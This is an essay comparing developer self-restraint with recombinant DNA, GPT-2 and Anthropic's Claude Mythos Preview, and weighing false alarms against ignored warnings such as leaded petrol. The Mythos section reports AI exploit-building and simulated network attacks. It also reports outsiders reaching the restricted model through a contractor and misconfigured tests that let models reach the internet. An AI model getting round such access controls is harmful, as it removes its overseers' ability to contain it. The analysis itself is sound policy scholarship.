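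The expensive testing rules for GM crops are a precedent for Castro and McLaughlin's worry. McGinnis's advice to wait, however, goes further than the evidence supports. The median answer in the AI Impacts survey was a 5 percent chance of extinction. That figure is compatible with a complete lack of consensus, but most people would not board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing. Waiting also runs into Collingridge's dilemma, because by the time regulators know enough to act, they may no longer be able to change much.

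Both camps cite Sunstein. McGinnis uses his criticism of strong precaution, but Druzin and colleagues point out that Sunstein also supports an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle". When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, he accepts a large margin of safety and asks regulators to achieve it by the least costly means. This position is close to Steel's and favours tests and supervision over a ban wherever they would be enough.

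### Does caution about AI cost little?

Three of Gardiner's conditions fit advanced AI fairly well. Experts' estimates of the danger differ too widely to count as reliable probabilities, and human extinction is unacceptable by almost any standard. It is more controversial to call extinction a realistic possibility, but many AI researchers take it seriously, whereas few plant scientists ever thought genetically modified maize could cause it.

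AI optimists deny the remaining condition, that people care relatively little about what they give up. They expect AI to cure diseases and make people much richer, and some have tried to estimate those gains. If they are right, a long delay would be like withholding a working Golden Rice from everyone who is ill. A patient with a fatal cancer would not accept today's medicine as a guaranteed minimum for another decade, though a healthy thirty-year-old might happily do so.

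The size of the loss depends on the precaution. A permanent ban on advanced AI would give up every benefit that only advanced AI can bring. If a government instead required six months of tests before the release of each new frontier model, people would keep the models they had and get the next one later. For a delay that short, Gardiner's condition is plausible for most people, though the delay would still harm patients who died waiting for a model that could have helped them. The case for caution is stronger if researchers use the time to make the systems safer.

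Maximin also depends on the cautious option guaranteeing a tolerable minimum. The Philippines could keep Golden Rice out of its fields whatever other countries did, but a country that stopped developing advanced AI would remain exposed to systems built elsewhere. It could therefore lose the benefits of AI and still suffer a catastrophe.

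## Recombinant DNA, GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview: developers who held back their own work

Developers sometimes hold back a new technology themselves, before any law requires them to. Biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, the AI company OpenAI delayed the full release of its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Developers usually understand a new technology before anyone else does, and they can act within days. But they are judging their own work, and rivals who disagree can keep developing the technology.

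### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, telephoned him to object that the bacteria might escape and carry tumour genes into people. Berg postponed the experiment. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer demonstrated a much easier method of putting foreign genes into the bacterium, one that many laboratories could copy.

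In July 1974 Berg, Cohen, Boyer and eight other scientists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can multiply in bacteria. The signatories acknowledged that they were judging a potential risk with hardly any data. Scientists in the West apparently complied. But the Soviet government was secretly setting up a weapons programme, Biopreparat, whose scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant germs.

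About 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to end the pause. They argued for three days. James Watson, who had signed the letter, now wanted to drop the restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, who had criticised Starr's arithmetic on reactors, feared that any recommendation would become law. On the third evening several lawyers explained that scientists might have to pay damages if an experiment made someone ill, and by many accounts this did much to persuade the doubters.

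The participants agreed to let most experiments resume, with containment that matched the estimated hazard. Joining DNA from bacteria that exchange genes in nature required little more than good laboratory practice. Work with animal viruses required restricted rooms, special cabinets, and bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory. The participants asked scientists to keep postponing a few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

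The weakened bacteria were a second barrier in case physical containment failed. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines with four levels of physical containment. For riskier work they also required strains so weak that no more than one bacterium in 100 million could survive outside the laboratory with the inserted DNA. A litre of dense culture holds about a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might still survive if someone poured it down the drain, which is why laboratories needed both barriers.

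A team led by Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of the NIH then tested the fear directly. They put DNA from polyoma, a virus that readily infects mice, into *E. coli*, and gave the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection. Almost none of the mice became infected, and even the most infectious combination was far less infectious than the virus itself. Other biologists had found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* colonised the gut poorly, and that bacteria cannot read most animal genes without help. The NIH relaxed its guidelines from January 1979 and again in 1980, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Critics pointed out that tests of one virus in one strain could not represent every experiment, but decades of genetic engineering under the looser rules have not produced the feared epidemic.

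The rules made some research harder while they lasted. In 1978 a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to Porton Down, a British government laboratory for biological defence, to find strict enough containment. Scientists working with Genentech, a new company, made the insulin first, using a gene that chemists had built from scratch, which the guidelines treated more leniently. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the rules by cloning the gene for rat insulin with a plasmid (a small ring of DNA for carrying genes) that the NIH had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the clones and started again.

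### Who was missing from Asilomar

Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had decided to impose and then lift the pause, although they were making public policy. The organisers had invited journalists and a few lawyers, but hardly anyone who could speak for laboratory cleaners, neighbours or the wider public. They had also kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. The historian Susan Wright and the policy scholar Sheldon Krimsky later argued that these choices narrowed the question of who should control a powerful technology, and for what purposes, to one about laboratory safety that only biologists could answer.

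The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible, since 140 people could hardly have settled the ethics of human genetics in four days. But it left out deliberate misuse, because containment prevents accidents and doesn't stop a government that wants dangerous germs, as the Soviet Union did when it ran Biopreparat.

Events in Cambridge, Massachusetts, cast doubt on the fear that the public would have forbidden the research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and appointed a board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work proceed under the NIH guidelines with some extra precautions. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because its rules were clear.

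### GPT-2 and the staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a sentence with several paragraphs of fluent, though often muddled, text. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and produce spam and abuse cheaply. It therefore released only the smallest of four versions and called its decision an experiment, adding that it was not sure it was right. Larger versions followed in stages. For three of them, researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the generated news stories:

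| Release in 2019 | Parameters (adjustable numbers that a model learns in training) | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

OpenAI used the time between releases to look for misuse. Its staff found people on online forums discussing how to abuse the model, but few had the skill to do it, and there was no strong evidence of actual abuse. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the largest model's output, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. Because the full version was only slightly more convincing than the one already public, withholding it offered little further protection.

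In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2 model, two Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy, which they had trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. From the start, critics had accused OpenAI of seeking publicity and of making it harder for academics to check its work.

Critics of warnings about AI now often cite the episode. In The Blaze (2026), James Czerniawski of the Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group, pointed out that Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was OpenAI's research director at the time. He wrote that GPT-2 did not destroy civilisation and that the failure of earlier predictions should make people demand evidence for new ones. The demand is reasonable, but OpenAI had warned of fake news, impersonation and spam, not the end of civilisation. Later models did make all three cheaper. In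 2024 OpenAI reported that covert influence campaigns linked to Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used its models, though without gaining much of an audience.

Jack Clark, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back on it in 2024. In excerpts published on the software developer Simon Willison's weblog, Clark argued that people who understand the technology can foresee what kind of harm will come, but have a poor record of predicting when it will come and how widespread and severe it will be. He thought this was a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify present policy. He also warned that governments seldom give back powers they have gained, although he still wanted them to monitor AI's capabilities and effects on society. The NIH guidelines are a counterexample to his warning, because officials relaxed them within three years. The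 people who wrote them worked closely with the scientists who had to follow them, and experiments could show whether the rules were too strict. Europe's restrictions on growing GM crops have lasted much longer, though the evidence on food safety is also reassuring.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, called Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a developer initially withheld from the public altogether. He thought the two cases were very different, because OpenAI had held back GPT-2 on general principle, without knowing what effect it would have, whereas Anthropic had a particular danger in mind.

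According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced the restriction on 7 April, the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. These abilities came from the model's general skill at programming and reasoning.

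Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws and repair them. Anthropic therefore gave the model to 11 partner organisations, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including suppliers of power, water and health care (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

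The British government's AI Security Institute tested the model independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also had it attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

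The simulated company had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say how it would do against well-defended ones. The institute's later report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, tested a newer version of the model. That version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

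### Was the danger exaggerated?

Some independent observers accepted Anthropic's reasons. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) supported giving the software industry time to prepare. Others suspected marketing. Financial Express' *Claude Mythos overhyped?* reported that Heidy Khlaaf, an expert on AI and security, complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model or tell how much people had helped it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus repeated her doubts but praised Anthropic's restraint. He wanted government oversight because competitors might not hold back.

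The security expert Bruce Schneier was harsher. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he called the project a fantastic public relations move and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He had noted earlier, in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026), that the British institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos and that anyone could use it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described GPT-5.5 as the second model to complete the simulated company attack.

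Much of the disagreement over Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities comes from treating two skills as one. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding a flaw from building an exploit, a working method for taking advantage of the flaw. Epoch combined about fifteen tests, which mostly measured exploit building, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people who had judged the two models equal had compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners.

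Schneier's case is stronger on finding flaws. In May, reports of serious flaws at 21 large organisations were 262 percent above their 2025 level. But Anthropic's free credits had also paid for much more searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a heavily audited program for transferring files, only one of its five reports turned out to be a vulnerability, and it was minor. Its main advantage in searching seems to be fewer false alarms, partly because it can build an exploit to check whether a flaw is real.

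### What people did with the head start

Withholding the model helped only if defenders repaired flaws before attackers could find them. Some did so quickly. Anthropic reported in a May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing the model, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Altogether, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws.

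Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible flaws in this software as serious. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of them and found that 91 percent were real and 62 percent were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they could not keep up.

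Anthropic said that so few fixes had appeared partly because little time had passed since its first reports. That explanation was less convincing nearly five months after the launch, when the security firm VulnCheck published a tally, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Fewer than one in ten of the 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's ledger listed 202 as fixed, although its dashboard listed 421. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent serious or critical and the maintainers 51.3 percent. Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that 91.4 percent of its findings were real, because Anthropic had withdrawn more findings than maintainers had fixed. Withdrawn and duplicate findings make up 9 percent of the ledger, which is compatible with the claim, but maintainers had yet to confirm most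 of the rest.

### Nine weeks later

On 2 June Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for a general release of a Mythos-class model. On 9 June it released one, Claude Fable 5, to the public (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* explains that Fable 5 shares its base model with the restricted Mythos 5 but blocks potentially harmful requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's announcements whether it finished its safeguards within the week or accepted weaker ones than it had said were needed.

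Control over the restricted model was also imperfect. Fortune (2026) reported that in April a group of outsiders gained access to it through a contractor, though apparently not to attack anyone. And keeping a model from the public does not contain it inside the company. As Czerniawski's column mentions, Anthropic later disclosed that badly configured tests had let its models reach the internet.

The flood of newly discovered software flaws did arrive, but only partly because of Mythos. In October, companies and governments rushed to repair two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Someone had found the flaws with an OpenAI model (AFP, *Tech debt coming due*, 2026). Some governments took their sites offline until they could repair them. Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reported that experts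 disagreed about whether a wave of successful attacks would follow.

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, told AFP that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6 percent of flaws and that this share was not rising. If the share stays constant, twice as many flaws would still mean twice as many exploited. But *This, I'm sorry to say, is just the opening chapter* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count in which the number of flaws needing urgent repair had hardly grown.

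Repairs can also cause damage. Within six days in November, failures hit Microsoft's online services, American air traffic, several banks and the National Security Agency's internal network. No company or agency blamed an attack, and most of the failures happened while someone was changing or repairing a system. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) noted that officials had publicly tied only the National Security Agency's failure to a flaw found with AI. When flaws are found faster, there is less time to test each repair, so a precaution against hackers can cause the kind of outage people feared hackers would cause.

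### When self-restraint holds

| | Recombinant DNA | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could anyone test the hazard? | Yes, in animals | The quality of the text, but not its effect on society | The ability to attack, but mostly on undefended networks |
| Who had to cooperate? | Many laboratories with a few public funders | One company, until others copied the model | One company, until rivals caught up |
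| Money at stake | Little at first | Little | A great deal |
| Length of restraint | Seven months, then rules that loosened over several years | Nine months | Nine weeks until a public version with safeguards |

The biologists' agreement was the hardest to reach, but it was also the most consistently followed. It covered a small part of their research, so they gave up little by complying. Most also depended on public grants, which the NIH could withdraw from anyone who ignored its guidelines. OpenAI and Anthropic could each hold back a model without anyone's consent, but they could not make other developers do the same.

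Money also weakens restraint, though less obviously. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in 1974, and by 1977 the race to clone insulin genes had led one laboratory to break the rules. Berg wrote in 2008 that a meeting like Asilomar would be harder to repeat because so many scientists now work for companies. Anthropic gave up sales by restricting Mythos Preview but gained attention and influential customers. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that the company was preparing for a possible stock market listing when it released the public version. Warning that a product is too powerful to sell also advertises it, so outsiders need independent tests, such as the British institute's, before they can trust the warning.

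People accept restraint more easily when they know what evidence would end it. The polyoma experiment gave the NIH a reason to loosen its rules. OpenAI never said how little misuse would justify a full release, though it released GPT-2 in stages and could have stopped after any of them. Anthropic made release conditional on better safeguards, but decided for itself when it had met that condition.

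All three groups could lift their restraint whenever they wished, but they could not always restore it. OpenAI could not recall copies of GPT-2 once it had published the model for anyone to download. Anthropic can withdraw Fable 5 because it runs the model on computers it controls or rents, but attackers would still know about any flaws they had already found with it. Releasing in stages is therefore most useful when a developer can still reverse the early stages.

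### When no disaster follows

When no harm follows a precaution, the danger may never have been serious, or the precaution may have removed it. The repair of the Y2K computer bug raises the same question. To tell which is more likely, it helps to check what happened after people lifted the precaution and whether they had changed anything in the meantime.

The bacteria in ordinary laboratories were no safer in 1985 than in 1974, and scientists were using them under much looser rules. Since no epidemic followed, the pause probably prevented none. It gave scientists time to find that out, but it delayed a few experiments by seven months and led to several years of burdensome rules for many more. Little changed during the nine months when OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, except that researchers built imperfect detectors. No wave of abuse followed the full release either, so withholding it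 was probably unnecessary.

Mozilla and others used Mythos Preview to repair flaws that an attacker with the same model might have found, so a year with few attacks would not show that the restriction was pointless. It would not show that the restriction worked either, because GPT-5.5 was on sale within weeks and attackers may have had little interest in those flaws. Security firms could learn more by watching for attacks on the flaws that the partners repaired early. Attacks that failed on updated systems would show that the head start protected someone.

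An unnecessary precaution can still have been sensible, because a delay that causes little disruption is worthwhile even against an unlikely danger if the harm would be great enough. But a false alarm can also make people less likely to believe later warnings. Seven years after OpenAI held back GPT-2, which now looks primitive, Czerniawski cited that decision as a reason to distrust Amodei about far more capable models.

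## Ignored warnings and false alarms: what the record of past technologies shows

Czerniawski's complaint about GPT-2 is an example of the common argument that fears about AI are probably wrong because most fears about past technologies proved wrong. People who favour the opposite conclusion can cite asbestos or leaded petrol, where correct warnings were ignored for decades. Readers can't learn anything about AI from either set of examples without asking how the examples were chosen.

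### Why many fears of technology come to nothing

In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, the psychologist Steven Pinker suggests that dark predictions fail because they treat technology as an unstoppable force and overlook the laws, customs and institutions through which people control it. In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum told Pinker's graduate class not to work on speech recognition, saying its only conceivable use was government surveillance. Most people now know it as a way to dictate messages. Pinker adds that governments persecuted writers more harshly in the age of quill and ink, and that the most technologically advanced countries tend to be the freest, which is the opposite of what one would expect if better technology caused repression.

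An explanation of this kind is more useful than a list of failed prophecies because readers can check whether it still applies. It depends on people noticing a harm and correcting it in time, and it holds less well where institutions are bad. China has used cameras and face recognition to police the Uyghurs. Pinker could fairly blame the government, but the cameras made its work easier. His remarks on AI are also out of date. He wrote that AI succeeded only at tasks that needed no abstract or stepwise reasoning, but it now solves open mathematical problems.

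Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, calls exaggerated reactions to new technology "technopanics". In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) describe how news coverage of AI moved within months from copyright and student cheating to human extinction, as newspapers competed for the most alarming headline. They fear that frightened politicians will pass rules that stifle useful inventions. They also grant that AI can pose real threats and that many of its critics are level-headed.

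Their signs of a technopanic include religious language about the end times, references to films such as *The Terminator*, and calls for sweeping regulation that don't mention what it would cost. Ignoring costs is a fault. But someone with good evidence of a great danger would also call for sweeping regulation, so we can't use such calls to tell panic from a sound warning.

The psychologist Amy Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, gives the fullest history of fears about new media. In 1941 Mary Preston, an American paediatrician, concluded that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema. She compared them to alcoholics. Later generations worried in similar terms about comics, television, video games and smartphones. Orben divides the cycle into four stages:

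1. The public becomes alarmed about a technology that takes up children's time.
2. Politicians gain attention by sharing the alarm, and ask scientists for answers.
3. The scientists start almost from nothing, because they have no theory that carries over from the previous technology.
4. Before they have useful results, a newer technology appears and the worry moves to it.

According to Orben, evidence never settled the worries about radio or comics, and society moved on without an answer, though people who cite this history often assume that research proved the fears groundless. She has little sympathy for precautionary bans, but she does not think new technology can be left alone. The University of Cambridge quotes a warning from her later work with a colleague named Matias that science cannot keep up with digital technology and that AI will expose society to further risks. The history shows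 that parents worry about almost any medium that absorbs their children, so the worry alone is poor evidence of harm.

### Leaded petrol and the burden of proof

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001, with a second volume in 2013) catalogues the opposite error, in which people ignored warnings that were right. The first volume covers 14 hazards, including radiation, which was injuring people by 1896; asbestos, which drew a clear warning in 1898; and CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, which drew one in 1974. Because the editors chose cases in which the warning had been right, the collection cannot show how often warnings are right, but it is useful for studying how people come to ignore them. Leaded petrol is one of its best-documented cases.

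In the early 1920s Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, or igniting their fuel too early. Alcohol also worked, as he had told fellow engineers, but it was expected to be less profitable. *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, by Herbert Needleman and Gee, recounts what followed. The industry had attacked Needleman's research on lead and children's intelligence, so he was a party to the dispute, but much of the account rests on letters and minutes from the time.

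In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would linger in busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked Midgley about this, he replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, but admitted that nobody had done experiments. Two years later five workers at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within days, some after hallucinations, and at least six had died at two other plants. One newspaper's headline, "Mad gas claims third victim", was as lurid as many warnings about AI, but the danger it reported was real.

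The Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. The two sides disagreed mainly about who bore the burden of proof. A doctor who had treated the workers wanted the petrol withheld until someone had conclusively shown that it was not poisonous. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the additive, called it an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. An Ohio health official, who was also a paid consultant to Ethyl, though few people knew it, argued that 27 months of sales would already have revealed any poisonings.

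Nobody could have met either standard in 1925. Slow poisoning takes years to appear and the public had hardly been exposed, so harm could not yet be shown, and safety could not be proved conclusively either. A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage hands and factory workers, and found no good grounds for a ban. But a sample that small can miss widespread harm. If an illness struck 1.2 percent of those exposed, a group of 252 would include no cases about one time in 20. In the American population of the day, 1.2 percent was about 1.4 million people.

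The committee knew that its study was too small and too short. It warned that longer exposure might cause harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The decision would have been a reasonable provisional one, of the kind the European Commission recommended in 2000, if the government had done that research. But the Public Health Service never did, and the industry funded all research for the next 40 years, while the burden of proof fell on people who had no money to meet it.

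The leaded gasoline industry's chief scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in farmers in a remote Mexican village. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and so harmless at those levels. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson, who had measured lead in ancient ice and other old samples, showed that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their pre-industrial ancestors. Kehoe's comparison groups had been exposed too. When a technology reaches everyone, researchers lose the unexposed group they need to detect its harms.

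General Motors turned against leaded petrol in 1970 because it ruined the catalytic converters that the company needed to meet new pollution rules. In December 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol to protect health. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule, stress in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation* (2009) how much it owed to independent scientists. The makers of lead additives sued, arguing that lead in the air had poisoned no one. An appeals court ruled in 1976 that under a precautionary law, regulation "should precede, and hopefully prevent, the perceived harm". Regulators therefore did not have to prove first that the harm had happened. Over the next four years, the use of lead in petrol halved and the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent.

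Predictions about the downsides of a precaution need as much scrutiny as predictions about the harms of a technology. The industry warned in advertisements that removing lead from gasoline would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000.

In July 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars. *Era of leaded petrol over* (UNEP, 2021) estimates that the bans prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, a rough figure from the organisation that led the campaign. *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022) estimates that Americans had lost 824 million IQ points to lead by 2015, or about 2.6 points each.

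Midgley's career also weakens one of Pinker's arguments about AI. Pinker finds it absurd that people could be gifted enough to build an all-powerful AI and foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. Midgley, who later invented CFCs, solved a hard problem in chemistry and then vouched for his product's safety without data.

### Counting the false alarms

While preparing the first volume, the agency's editors asked industry representatives for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they thought suitable. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume, Hansen and Tickner compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares" and interviewed experts. Most of the cases came from a few books by critics of regulation.

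They counted a case as a false alarm if it met two conditions. The authorities had to have acted against a suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. Only four cases qualified. Their full list breaks down like this:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Genetically modified organisms |
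| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only some of the risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

The other three false alarms were the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, the long reluctance to approve irradiated food, and a decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case the previous year's blight came back. Flu and blight are not technologies, so only two of the four false alarms were about something people had made.

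Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that fear of them is misplaced, but their method cannot support this. They tested cases that critics had called false alarms, which shows how often the critics were right by this definition. To learn how often precaution goes wrong, they would have needed a random sample of precautions.

The definition also makes false alarms hard to find. A suspected hazard can stay "uncertain" for decades, because scientists can seldom show that something is harmless. Of the 32 cases that Hansen and Tickner classified as real or false, four (one in eight) were false. If half of the 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless, and regulators had acted on them, the share would be 20 out of 64, or nearly a third. If all did, it would be more than half. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to the "real" cases, arguing that Hansen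 and Tickner treated regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as measurements and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes.

Hansen and Tickner count only cases in which a government acted, which excludes some of the clearest scares. After a study of 12 children suggested in 1998 that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might be linked to autism, vaccination rates in Britain fell. Large studies found no link. No government restricted the vaccine, so Hansen and Tickner leave this scare out, although it belongs in any count of how often public fears are right. They also leave out the panics over radio and television that Orben describes. Their study does show that critics' lists of groundless scares included many real hazards, among them passive smoking and damage to the ozone layer.

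The swine flu campaign, like the recombinant DNA pause, may have been sensible even though it proved unnecessary. In 1976 a new flu virus infected a dozen soldiers at an American base, and one died. President Ford asked for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the country about $7 billion. If vaccination could have prevented half the financial loss from a similar pandemic, it was worth the money as long as the chance of one was above about 4 percent. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the campaign after reports linked the vaccine to a rare paralysing illness. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread. That would have spared people the side effects, but the vaccine might have been distributed too late if a pandemic had come.

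### The year 2000 problem

The Y2K bug arose because programmers had for decades stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read "00" as 1900. By common estimates, organisations worldwide spent about $300 billion finding and fixing such programs. Some commentators predicted failing banks and long power cuts. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and the editor's introduction to Pinker's essay lists the bug among imaginary disasters, alongside Frankenstein's monster.

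Other evidence shows that the date fault was real, though the low number of failures in 2000 cannot by itself show whether the repairs were needed. Engineers could set the clock on a test system forward and watch it fail. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills, which crashed when customers paid with cards expiring in 2000. Some errors also escaped the repairs. A hospital laboratory in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong estimates of their chance of having a child with Down's syndrome.

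The best evidence against the Y2K repairs is that those who made few of them had few serious failures. Italy, Russia and South Korea did far less than the United States or Britain, as did many schools and small firms. The economist John Quiggin argued that for most systems it would have been cheaper to wait and repair whatever broke. But the comparison makes doing little look safer than it was, because the countries that did little generally relied less on old computers and received software that foreign suppliers had already corrected.

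Banks and utilities probably did need to repair their main systems to fix the year 2000 bug, while other organisations wasted money checking equipment that hardly used dates. A simple count of failed predictions would group the programmers who correctly warned about the bug with the people who stocked up for a collapse of civilisation that never came.

Measurement can keep people from mistaking a heeded warning for a false alarm. Although the worst did not happen with CFCs, few people now call the warning about them a false alarm, because instruments recorded the loss of ozone and then its slow recovery after governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases.

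### Choosing the reference class

Anyone who predicts how AI will turn out from past technologies needs a reference class, the set of past cases to treat as similar. Different classes give different answers:

| Reference class | Examples | How the warnings turned out |
|---|---|---|
| Media | Novels, radio, comics, television | Nobody established the grave harms, and the worry moved on |
| Toxic substances | Lead, asbestos, saccharin | Many were right, often decades early, and some were wrong |
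| Weapons | Nuclear and biological weapons | The danger was real, but many predictions of imminent disaster failed |

In 1960 C. P. Snow, a British novelist trained as a scientist, said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years. His prediction is an example of the last row of the table.

A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much the choice of past technologies matters. If something has never happened in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of it happening in the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2). If someone lists 98 technologies that people feared, none of which wiped out humanity, the chance that the next one will is 1 in 100, which would still be alarming. If the list contains only technologies that might plausibly kill most people, say nuclear weapons and engineered germs, the chance is 1 in 4. Neither figure is a serious estimate for AI,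 because the rule assumes that the trials are alike, and people disagree about whether they are.

It makes more sense to choose a separate class for each fear, based on how the harm would happen. The worry that chatbots make teenagers lonely resembles the worries Orben describes, and people should be slow to believe it without good data. The worry that AI helps attackers belongs with weapons. The fear that developers will lose control of a superintelligence has no close precedent, so we can learn almost nothing about it from the history of radio. Those who expect AI to spread slowly compare it to electricity, which is another class.

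People who fear AI also pick convenient comparisons. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) likens those who dismiss the risk to tobacco companies and climate change deniers. He has a point about conflicts of interest, but the case against tobacco rested on decades of data about smokers. Yampolskiy concedes that the evidence about superintelligence is weaker because no such system exists to test.

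### What survivors can and cannot learn

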